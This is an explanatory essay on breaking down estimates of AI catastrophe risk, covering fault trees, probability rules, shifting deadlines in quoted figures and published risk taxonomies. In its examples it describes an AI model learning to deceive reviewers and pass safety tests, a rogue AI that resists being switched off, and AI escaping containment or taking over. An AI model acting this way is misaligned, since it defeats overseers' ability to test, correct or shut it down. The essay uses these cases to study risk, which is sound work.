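# Estimating overall AI risk when technical, governance and competitive failures combine

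## What a breakdown by failure pathway is

A breakdown by failure pathway is a way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by describing the routes by which it could happen, assigning a probability to each route or to the events along it, and combining these into one overall figure. That figure is informally called p(doom). People often quote theirs without stating the outcome or deadline they mean, but the outcome is usually something like an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

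The method comes from safety engineering. It was first used on a large scale in a 1975 US study of reactor accidents, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). AI researchers have borrowed it for at least a decade, though *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes AI risk modelling as in its early stages compared with risk modelling in other safety-critical industries.

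### Three kinds of failure

A technical failure happens when an AI system does not behave as its developers intended and their safeguards do not stop it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which training rewards a model for answers that trick its human reviewers. The model learns to look well behaved, and later takes harmful actions that nobody asked for.

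In a governance failure, those with authority over AI do not set, enforce or follow adequate rules. They include company boards as well as governments, so a developer that ignores its own safety policy counts. A mild case is the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers, which calls for "state of the art" methods of risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define these methods and that experts do not agree on what they are. A regulator would therefore struggle to show that any company had fallen short.

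A competitive failure occurs when rivalry leads companies or states, even careful ones, to take risks that each would rather avoid. Suppose two companies would both like another three months of safety testing, but each releases now because it expects the other to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes this sort of pressure to deploy before adequate testing.

### Pathways and contributing causes

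A failure pathway is a whole route from present conditions to a specified bad outcome. Each thing that had to go wrong along the way is a contributing cause. A pie chart that divides the risk into, say, 50% technical, 30% governance and 20% competitive failure usually confuses the two.

Suppose a company trains a model that has learned to deceive its reviewers. A few more months of testing would have exposed the deception, but the company cuts testing short because a rival is about to release. The national regulator has doubts about the launch but no legal power to delay it. The company releases the model, and people eventually lose control of it permanently. In this story, removing any one of the deception, the race or the regulator's weakness would have prevented the catastrophe. The case is therefore a single pathway with three contributing causes, and it doesn't belong to only one category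 of failure.

In the diagrams engineers draw of how a system can fail, an OR gate means that the event above it happens if at least one of the events below it happens, and an AND gate means that all of them must happen. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) state in *Fault Tree Handbook*, a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that "causality never passes through an OR-gate". Their example is a valve stuck closed. The events under the OR gate are "closed due to hardware failure", "closed due to human error" and "closed due to testing", and each is a more specific description of the closed valve. The events under an AND gate, however, jointly cause the event above it. For example, a plant loses all its on-site DC power if two diesel generators and a battery all fail, though none of those failures alone is a loss of all power.

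An item on a list of AI risks is therefore a pathway only if, as worded, it already amounts to the outcome. "A deceptive AI system takes lasting control of the world" meets this test. "Governments fail to regulate" does not, because governments fail to regulate many things without causing extinction, so it belongs under an AND gate with the other conditions the outcome requires. Vesely and colleagues treat causes that hang directly from an OR gate as a sign of a missing AND gate, and the three-slice pie seems to have this problem.

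A pie chart could still work if each slice were a whole route to catastrophe, such as "technical failure alone, with sound rules and no race". But most of the probability might well move into a new slice for combinations. Grey and Segerie expect most real AI risks to involve several factors at once. They class race dynamics, corporate indifference and coordination failures as amplifiers of every risk, separate from their main causal categories. Their expectation is a judgement, because there is no sample of AI catastrophes to count.

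### The probability rules

Because there is no sample to count, these estimates are credences rather than frequencies. A credence is a probability that expresses a person's degree of belief. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) explains this using a lottery basket that holds coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident in it as one should be of drawing number 632 or lower while blindfolded. This definition also works for one-off events.

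Kaplan and Garrick saw nothing wrong with this. When there is too little data, they wrote, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". They also held that two rational people with identical evidence must reach the same number. That is harder to believe about AI, where well-informed people who have read much the same material give very different estimates.

A conditional probability is the probability of one event assuming another has happened. The chance that the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace is 4 in 52. If that card is an ace and stays out of the deck, the chance that the next card is an ace falls to 3 in 51.

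The "and" rule uses conditional probabilities. For events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where the bar means "given". Two aces in a row therefore have a probability of 4/52 × 3/51, which is 1 in 221.

Two events are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other. P(B | A) then equals P(B), so the probability of both events is P(A) × P(B). Vesely and colleagues consider two amplifiers side by side, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is one in a million. That figure depends heavily on independence, which does not hold under common-cause failure, where one event or condition disables several safeguards together.

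Events are mutually exclusive if they cannot both happen, and for these the "or" rule is just addition. A die shows 1 or 2 with a probability of 1/6 + 1/6, or 1/3. If both events can happen, addition counts the overlap twice, so the general rule takes it off once:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The chance that a die shows a 2 or an even number is 1/6 + 1/2 − 1/6, which is 1/2. Plain addition gives 2/3. It is never too low, so it still provides an upper bound.

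The chance that at least one of several independent events happens is 1 minus the chance that none of them does. Three independent pathways of 10% each give 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, a little less than the 30% from adding them.

(Independent and mutually exclusive are easy to mix up, and they are close to opposites. If two events exclude each other, learning that one has happened sends the probability of the other to zero.)

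### Fault trees, event trees and the definition of risk

A fault tree is a diagram built backwards from a failure. The analyst picks one bad outcome, the "top event", asks what could directly cause it, and joins the answers with AND and OR gates. The analyst then does the same for each cause until the remaining events are simple enough to estimate.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew an early fault tree for AI. Their top event is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. For it to happen, six conditions must all hold:

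- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible
- people build an AI capable of it
- containment fails
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting unsafely

Further down, OR gates divide several of these conditions into variants, often with a box marked "other" for variants the analysts had not thought of. They put no numbers on any of it. At two points, they could not tell whether safety measures back each other up or are each indispensable, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?".

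That honesty is worth copying, because the choice of gate can matter more than the numbers. Barrett and Baum are inconsistent about one gate. They write that containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but the next sentence restates this as the AI taking off *and* escaping containment. If each failure has a 50% chance and the two are independent, the chance that containment fails is 75% with "or" and 25% with "and".

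Their diagram also puts governance roughly where a contributing cause should go. Review boards for risky research appear as an influence on other boxes, such as whether anyone builds the AI or builds it without containment, rather than as a separate branch.

An event tree instead works forward from a first event. One by Touzet and colleagues starts when a model that can write highly convincing phishing messages is released to the public without sufficient safeguards. The tree branches on whether anyone adapts the model for cyberattacks, then, if someone does, on whether existing defences detect the new method, and, if they don't, on whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread failure of the power grid.

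Nuclear analysts use both kinds of tree together. As the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* describes it, an event tree traces what follows from a challenge to the plant, and a fault tree shows how each system that should respond could fail. The analysts estimate the frequency of every sequence that damages the reactor core, then add the frequencies.

Jackson and colleagues argue that the classical methods do not carry over well to AI without adaptation, because they assume that analysts can identify in advance the ways a system might fail. A reactor has known components and a known operating range, but a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings, has opaque decision logic, and can fail in ways that hide the error. The trees are still useful for organising an argument about AI, but the fact that a diagram looks complete is much weaker evidence that it is complete than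 it would be for a cooling system.

Much of this work rests on Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk, under which a risk analysis establishes what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The result is a table in which each row lists a scenario, its probability and its damage. Kaplan and Garrick wanted the scenarios to be mutually exclusive, so that no event appears in two rows. They also added a final row for everything the analyst had not thought of. In AI estimates, this row is the residual category, which holds the probability of outcomes that no listed pathway describes.

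They disliked the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever the products match. By their standard, p(doom) is a limited summary. It adds up the probabilities of the rows that reach a chosen level of damage and leaves out the rest of the table, including every catastrophe from which humanity recovers.

### Four ways to combine the parts

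Nearly every published breakdown combines its parts in one of four ways, or in some mixture of them. The numbers below are invented.

| Form | How the parts combine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in a chain | Multiply the probabilities, each given the steps before it | 50% × 40% × 20% = 4% |
| Safeguards that must all fail | Multiply the probabilities of failure, each given the failures before it | 10% × 30% = 3% |
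| Conditions weighted by likelihood | Multiply the risk under each condition by that condition's probability, then add | Race: 40% × 20%. No race: 60% × 5%. Total: 11% |
| Parallel pathways | Add the pathways and take off any overlap | 4% + 3% − 1% = 6% |

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) quotes a formula for a chain of events from earlier work by Wisakanto and colleagues. It multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. The NRC sums over accident sequences, which are parallel pathways.

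Chains and safeguards use the same arithmetic, but they deserve separate treatment because the same people often build the safeguards with the same threat in mind, so whatever defeats one is more likely to defeat the next. Weighting by conditions is the natural way to include governance and competition. The estimator asks how likely a race is and how much more dangerous AI would be in one, rather than what share of the risk is competitive.

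### Why people make breakdowns

One reason to break down a risk estimate is to find out where people disagree. Two people can both put the overall risk at 10% when one puts 50% on somebody building a dangerous system and 20% on the safeguards failing, and the other puts 20% on the first and 50% on the second. Murray and colleagues make a related case for using numbers instead of words. A prediction that harm will rise "significantly" is hard to falsify, but if modellers predict a tenfold rise in damages and the yearly figures don't show it, they have something specific to review.

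A breakdown can also help people choose where to work. Halving the probability of any step in a chain halves the probability of the whole chain, so the choice depends on which step is easiest to halve and whether it also appears in other pathways. Murray and colleagues single out cases in which one AI capability opens up several pathways, so that a safeguard aimed at that capability helps block all of them. Choosing where to work doesn't strictly require numbers. Barrett and Baum offered their unquantified tree as a guide to which early events to watch for and which interventions might help.

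People also use breakdowns to check a gut figure. Someone who feels that the risk is about 30%, but whose own steps multiply out to 4%, has to revise one or the other. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantifying AI risk, warn against giving numbers extra weight for looking precise, so the calculation alone is not a reason to prefer the 4%. The gut figure may be wrong, but the list of pathways may also be too short. Vesely and colleagues had seen reliability calculations produce absurdly low failure probabilities, such as 10⁻¹⁶. They took such a number to mean that the system would fail at a much higher rate, in some way the analyst had not considered.

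## Fixing the outcome and the deadline

The first step in breaking down the risk estimate is to decide what counts as the bad outcome and by when it has to happen. These choices can change the final figure more than any later modelling.

### One person's estimates, from 11% to 46%

In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who then ran the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, published a list of personal estimates called *My views on doom*. Christiano had quoted a few numbers on a podcast and seen people misinterpret them, so the list answers several versions of the question separately. It has three main figures:

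- AI takeover: 22%. This is 15% for AI systems that humans build, plus 7% for a later takeover by smarter AI that those systems build in turn.
- Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete: 20%. This is 11% for deaths because of a takeover, plus 9% for other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism.
- Humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same ten years: 46%. This is the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths without a takeover, and 15% for everything else, such as a permanent dystopia.

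Adding the three headline figures would give 88%, which is far too high because they overlap. The 11% for deaths in a takeover is included in both the 22% and the 20%, and the 46% includes both of those totals. Splitting the estimates into mutually exclusive parts makes the overlap easier to see.

| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| Takeover, and most humans die | 11% |
| Takeover, but most humans survive | 11% |
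| No takeover, but most humans die | 9% |
| Neither, but the future is irreversibly damaged | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The first two rows add up to the 22% for takeover, and the first and third add up to the 20% for mass death. The chance of takeover, mass death or both is the sum of the first three rows, 31%. The general "or" rule gives the same answer, since 22% + 20% − 11% = 31%.

Christiano estimates an 11% chance that AI takes over and kills most people, and a 46% chance that humanity ruins its future soon after building powerful AI. A journalist could quote either number correctly and call it his p(doom).

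Even this careful list is inconsistent about deadlines and outcomes. The takeover figure has no deadline, although the 46% that includes it does. When a reader asked about this, Christiano replied that almost all of the takeover risk falls within the ten years. The list also describes the 9% in two ways, first as the chance that "most" humans die, by which Christiano meant more than half, and then as a chance of extinction when it is included in the 46%. Christiano conceded that this was imprecise.

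He asked readers to treat all the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", and said that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. With this much noise, the gap between 20% and 22% is meaningless. But the 11% must be lower than the 46%, however much his answers vary, because takeovers that kill most people are a subset of damaged futures.

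Christiano's ten years also start when powerful AI arrives, so setting a calendar deadline requires a forecast of when that will be. Suppose someone accepts the 20% for mass death, thinks it would be the same whenever powerful AI arrived, and gives a 60% chance of arrival by 2035. The chance that most humans die by 2045 is then at least 60% × 20%, or 12%. It is somewhat higher because AI that arrives in 2038 could also kill most humans by 2045.

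### How a ten-year deadline became 2030

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, resigned on 8 September 2026 and warned that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, backed the warning on the social network X and estimated the probability that all humans will die: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger's deadline is therefore about September 2036.

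Within two weeks, several writers had moved the deadline for Hubinger's estimate to 2030. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's words in full, but a few lines later refers to the greater than 10% chance that AI will "destroy us by 2030". Coxon's phrase "end of the decade" may have caused the confusion. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attaches Hubinger's number to Coxon's deadline, although Chen's summary below it keeps the two statements separate. By 21 September, a national newspaper, The Irish Times, had repeated the error in *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026).

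Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, kept the ten-year period but added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's sentence. The condition matters because a 10% risk without safeguards is compatible with a much lower overall risk if good safeguards are likely.

Sources also differ on which outcome an estimate refers to. Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of a "catastrophic outcome" at 10% to 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) presents 25% as his estimate of human extinction. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

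### Forecasts with a written definition

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and machines predict events, avoids much of this trouble by writing its outcomes down. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, launched on 11 September 2026, takes the median forecast of four leading AI models. Each week, the models search the web, read sources and give probabilities with short reasons.

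AIRO's main question is whether AI will be the "proximate cause" of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. At launch, the median forecast was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050, with individual models ranging from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) later put AIRO's 2050 figure at less than 5%. The weekly updates may explain the difference.

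The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed its panel of human experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts forecast this first without any assumption about AI progress, then for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

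| Median forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO's AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Expert panel, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Expert panel, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Changing the deadline from 2030 to 2100 multiplies the experts' figure by about 17. Changing the outcome, with the same experts and the same deadline, multiplies it by about 30. The median expert gave the catastrophe a 2% chance by 2050, and gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by then.

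A death toll of 10% is easy to check, but it is a poor proxy for existential catastrophe. It includes disasters from which humanity would recover and leaves out takeovers in which nearly everyone survives, which may make up much of Christiano's second row. The 2% therefore can't be treated as an upper or lower limit on existential risk. AIRO addresses this with a separate question about human disempowerment.

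Definitions can also make a disagreement look larger or smaller than it is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project that brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting events. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. When the question covered the next thousand years and included major population declines and very low self-reported well-being as well as extinction, the medians were 40% and 30%.

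The broader question changed both the outcome and the deadline, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed. Timing clearly played a part, since the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A deadline of 2100 falls between those dates, so a forecast for that year mixes a person's view of how dangerous AI is with their view of how soon it will matter.

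### Converting between deadlines

To compare forecasts with different deadlines, people often convert them to a yearly risk. Let h be the probability of a catastrophe in any one year, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through that year is 1 − h. If h stays the same, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − h)ⁿ, so the probability of a catastrophe within n years is

P = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

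If Hubinger's figure is exactly 10% over ten years and the yearly risk h is constant, then (1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.9, which gives h ≈ 1.05%. Over the four years or so to the end of 2030, the risk is 1 − 0.9895⁴, or about 4.1%. The misquoted version shortens the deadline to four years but keeps the 10%, which requires a yearly risk of about 2.6%. Over ten years that comes to 23%, more than double the risk Hubinger described.

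The formula assumes that every year is equally dangerous, which is doubtful for AI. Scribner cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that current systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. On that view, the risk of a takeover is close to zero now and will rise as AI improves. It could fall later if people learn to control powerful AI or hand control to AI systems that remain safe. Christiano's estimates follow this pattern, with nearly all the takeover risk in the ten years after powerful AI arrives.

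AIRO's forecasts show how badly a constant rate can fail. At launch, the forecast for the following 12 months was 0.01%. Extending that rate to the end of 2050 gives about 0.24%, but the models forecast 6% for that period.

The longer forecasts imply a yearly risk that rises after 2030 and falls by about half after 2050. AIRO gives a 99.53% chance of no catastrophe by the end of 2030 and a 94% chance of none by the end of 2050. Dividing the second by the first gives a 94.4% chance of no catastrophe in the twenty years between, or an average risk of 0.29% a year. The same method gives 0.11% a year up to 2030 and 0.14% a year from 2051 to 2100. These numbers are rough because the median at each date may come from different models.

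The human experts' medians imply a much flatter path, of about 0.07%, 0.09% and 0.06% a year over the same periods. The experts may expect a fairly steady risk, or they may disagree about when the dangerous years will come, in which case taking medians could make the path look flat. We can't tell which from the medians alone.

Another problem is that nobody knows the yearly risk, h. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI carries a yearly risk of 2% and a 50% chance that it carries none. Their estimate of the risk in the first year is 1%. Putting 1% into the formula gives an 87% chance of catastrophe within 200 years, but the right answer given their beliefs is about 49%. It can never exceed 50%, because they think there is a 50% chance that AI carries no risk. Each year without a catastrophe is some evidence that AI is harmless, so their estimate of the yearly risk should fall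 over time even if the actual danger stays the same.

When the yearly risk varies, the estimator can give each year its own value and calculate the total risk as 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ). This reflects the variation more faithfully than the simple formula, but it requires a view about when the risk is higher or lower.

Converting a forecast to another deadline is still useful when the two dates are close. At AIRO's average rate for 2031 to 2050, its forecast for September 2036 comes to about 2%. Hubinger's figure for that date is at least five times as high. Comparing the misquoted 10% by 2030 with AIRO's 0.47% would have given a difference of more than 20 times, mostly because of the wrong deadline. The remaining difference is a real disagreement, and it is probably larger than five times because Hubinger was talking about the death of everyone, while AIRO's outcome requires the death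 of only a tenth of people.

### Deaths "from AI" and assumed safety efforts

Suppose two countries race to build military AI, and one starts a nuclear war because it fears it is about to fall behind, even though all the AI systems work as intended. Christiano would not call the resulting deaths "from AI", but he counted such deaths in the 20% because they would happen soon after powerful AI is built. AIRO's "proximate cause" wording would probably exclude them, since the immediate cause is a decision to launch missiles.

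In a breakdown that includes governance and competitive failures, a narrow rule about which causes count excludes many of the pathways through which those failures do the most damage, so the resulting figure will make the risk look mostly technical.

The expert panel faced the same question. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and from AI at 10%. Experts who attributed a high share of the risk to AI argued that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the dangers that don't involve AI were substantial. A looser rule about what counts as "from AI" would raise the 10%, but not much past 15%, since that figure already includes every cause.

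An estimator also has to decide whether the figure allows for future efforts to prevent the catastrophe. Christiano's estimates do. He put the chance of takeover by AI that humans build at 15%, and thought it would be more like 50% if nobody tried to avoid it. People who want to show how much safety work is needed may prefer an estimate that leaves out those efforts, but people planning around what will actually happen need one that includes them. Mixing the two in one breakdown can count the benefit of safety work twice, by multiplying a low estimate that already assumes good safeguards by the chance that safeguards fail.

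Four lines, written before any probabilities, are enough to fix all of this. For example:

- Outcome: an AI takeover, or the death of more than half of all humans within five years. An event that is both counts once.
- Deadline: 31 December 2045, whether or not anyone has built powerful AI by then.
- Deaths from AI: all deaths that would not have happened without AI more capable than that of 2026, including deaths in wars between humans.
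- Safety efforts: those that the estimator actually expects companies and governments to make.

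## Listing the pathways

With the outcome fixed, the next step is to list the routes that lead to it. Anyone who plans to put probabilities on a list and add them up needs it to pass three tests:

- No overlap. If a catastrophe fits under two entries, the sum counts it twice.
- No gaps. If a catastrophe fits under no entry, the sum is too low.
- Entries of the same kind. Each one should be a whole pathway, not a contributing cause.

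Most published lists fail at least one of these tests, usually because they were meant to organise research or policy rather than to have their entries added up.

### Three published lists

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers by type of cause for a general audience. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AI that matches highly skilled adults at most non-physical tasks. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies events in which all or almost all humans are killed.

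| List | Entries | What separates the entries |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use, AI race, organisational risks, rogue AI | Whether the cause is intentional, environmental, accidental or internal to the AI |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Which safety measures would help |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Unintentional killing, and intentional killing by states, institutions, individuals or AI | Whether anyone meant to kill, and who |

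### Why an AI race is not a pathway

The 2023 list contains different kinds of entries. "Rogue AI" is a route to harm. In one story by Hendrycks and colleagues, a company trains a system that develops a goal of self-preservation and learns to pass every safety test. People come to depend on it until shutting it down would be extremely disruptive. The system then prevents people from switching off its hardware and begins to harm those who get in its way.

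An "AI race", like a failure to regulate, is only a contributing cause. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how it makes the other entries more likely. A race might push a company to spend less on information security, so that one of its AI systems leaks and is used in a malicious attack. In another example, a race and a weak safety culture lead researchers to mistake general progress in AI for progress in safety. They have less time to learn how to control their systems, and the company releases one that escapes control.

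Listing an AI race alongside the pathways it makes more likely leads to double counting. Suppose a race is 60% likely, and the chance of a rogue AI catastrophe is 10% with a race and 5% without one. The overall chance of a rogue AI catastrophe is then 60% × 10% + 40% × 5%, or 8%. It would be 5% if a race were impossible, so the race adds 3 percentage points, which the 8% already includes. Listing rogue AI at 8% and the race at 3%, then adding them, gives 11% because it counts those 3 points twice.

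Some of the material under the race heading does describe a route. For instance, automated weapons could turn a small accident into a war before humans can step in. An estimator could keep "war" as an entry and treat the race as a cause of both war and rogue AI. "Organisational risks" needs similar treatment, because a weak safety culture is a condition that allows accidents, which may or may not grow into a catastrophe.

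Some categories in the list also overlap. The list puts the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents under malicious use, but if those agents take over the world, the result is also a rogue AI catastrophe.

### Overlap and gaps in Google DeepMind's list

Shah and colleagues define their four areas more precisely:

- Misuse: a user tells the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent.
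- Mistakes: the AI causes harm without realising it. An AI that runs a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks: harm comes from the interactions of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented it.

They warn that the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to steal a copy of it, which would be both misalignment and misuse. This overlap is harmless when planning safety work, because a developer can apply the measures for both, but adding up the risks from each area would count such a case twice.

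The definitions also leave a gap. Suppose the head of an AI company uses the company's own obedient model to seize power permanently. The resulting dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe, but it fits none of the four categories. The developer intends the harm, so it is neither misuse nor misalignment. The AI understands what it is doing, so it isn't a mistake. One person could have prevented it by deciding differently, so it isn't a structural risk.

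The structural category includes only part of the effect of competition. If a race leads a company to release a misaligned system too early and the system takes over, the catastrophe counts as misalignment under these definitions, however much the race contributed, because aligning that one system would have prevented it.

Many other lists divide the subject in different ways. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reviewed many of them and found their coverage and categories "fairly subjective". Chin instead describes each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm, whether it comes from humans or AI, and whether it involves one agent or many. This helps people notice neglected types of risk, but six of the dimensions have two settings and one has three, which makes 192 combinations, too many to estimate one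 by one.

### Sorting scenarios by questions

A more manageable way to avoid gaps is to sort scenarios with a few questions that have a complete set of answers. This is the method of Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician. Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately announced a move from mathematical research to AI safety, as Gowers (2026) recounts in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*

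Critch and Tsimerman first ask whether the killing was intentional or unintentional. If it was intentional, they ask whether a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system intended it. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the first one it fits, in that order.

The first question covers every case, because a mass killing either had an intent to kill behind it or didn't. The second is nearly as complete, although a loose political movement might be hard to classify. The rule about order removes the overlap, but it also affects how probability is divided between categories. If a government and an AI system both intend to kill, the event counts as killing by a state. Putting AI first would move some probability from "states" to "AI" without changing the total.

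Intent is also harder to judge than it sounds. Critch and Tsimerman count an event as intentional even if someone meant to kill only some people and nearly everyone died as a result. In their scenario for states, rival countries program drone fleets to attack automatically when an opponent crosses a line. Each attack sets off another, and the war kills almost everyone, an outcome that no government wanted and that many people would call an accident.

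Conversely, a strict reader could call their unintentional scenario intentional. Robots come to dominate the economy and politics, solar panels replace farmland, and most humans starve, but along the way the machines kill violent protesters on purpose. Two people who agree about every event in these scenarios could therefore classify them differently and give different probabilities for each category.

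Whether the list is complete also depends on which outcome is being estimated. The list covers killing, so it leaves out extinction through falling birth rates, an omission that Critch and Tsimerman acknowledge. It also leaves out futures in which people survive but lose control. These gaps could matter a great deal. Paul Christiano put the probability of an irreversibly damaged future at 46%, and at most the 20 percentage points that involved mass death would fit on this list.

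The same method works for other outcomes. For the one defined in the previous section, an AI takeover or the death of more than half of humanity, an estimator could use the first of these entries that fits:

- AI systems gain lasting control of the world, suddenly or gradually, whether or not people die.
- States fight a war that kills more than half of humanity.
- A smaller group deliberately kills more than half of humanity.
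- More than half of humanity dies in some other way.

This list has no gaps or overlap, and each entry is a form of the outcome. An AI race, a weak regulator or a deceptive model could contribute to any of the four. The last entry covers whatever the other three leave out, including an AI system that kills most people without gaining control. It is the hardest to estimate because it doesn't bring any particular story to mind.

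### What happens when branches disappear

A 1978 psychology experiment suggests that people underestimate such entries. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, who describe it in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), showed college students a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

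Other students saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. The researchers warned them that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. The missing causes now belonged under "other", so that branch should have grown by the full share of the missing branches, but it grew by much less. The researchers then repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

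| Who judged, and which branches were missing | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the cut tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Most of the missing probability went to the branches people could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43% in the first group of students.

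In Slovic and colleagues' figures, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability to "other", against 16% for students who saw the same cut tree. That seems a little better than the paper's description of the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. The two groups of mechanics were small (13 and 16 people), but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

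Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People may judge a cause by how easily it comes to mind, trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, or be unsure which branch a cause belongs to. The results supported the first explanation.

In a second car study, which is even more relevant to AI estimates, people who saw a cut tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. A short list may therefore lower the overall estimate as well as distort the shares.

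Slovic and colleagues also collected examples of what technical experts tend to leave out. One was human error, as when operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problem. Another was how people respond to safety measures. Dams and levees made flood plains feel safe, so people built more there, and average yearly losses rose even though floods were rarer. If AI engineers make similar omissions, their lists will be weakest on governance and competitive failures. They might, for example, count the benefit of a new safety technique but overlook that companies will respond by giving AI more control.

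### How detail raises an estimate

Adding detail has the opposite effect. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) found that people judge an event more likely when its description spells out some of the ways it could happen, and less likely when the description spells out the alternatives to it. For example, people put a higher probability on death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than on death from "natural causes", although both descriptions cover the same deaths.

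People might take the extra detail as a hint that those causes are common. To check this, the researchers asked people to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. A random digit gives no hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

A sceptic could fairly use this result against long lists of AI disasters. Someone who splits "AI takeover" into six vivid stories and leaves "things go well" as a single line will probably give a higher figure for takeover than someone who uses a single line for each. The car experiment supports the reply that a short list makes people forget real dangers. Both experiments show that people's answers change with the level of detail, but neither shows which level gives the right answer.

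As a precaution, forecasters can describe the good outcomes in as much detail as the bad ones. They can also make the estimate twice, with a short list and a long one, and treat the difference as a rough measure of how much the wording matters. Tversky and Koehler found a smaller effect when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities, so it may also help to ask how many of 100 possible futures end in a takeover. That probably won't remove the effect entirely, since the students in the car experiment were already thinking about 100 failures.

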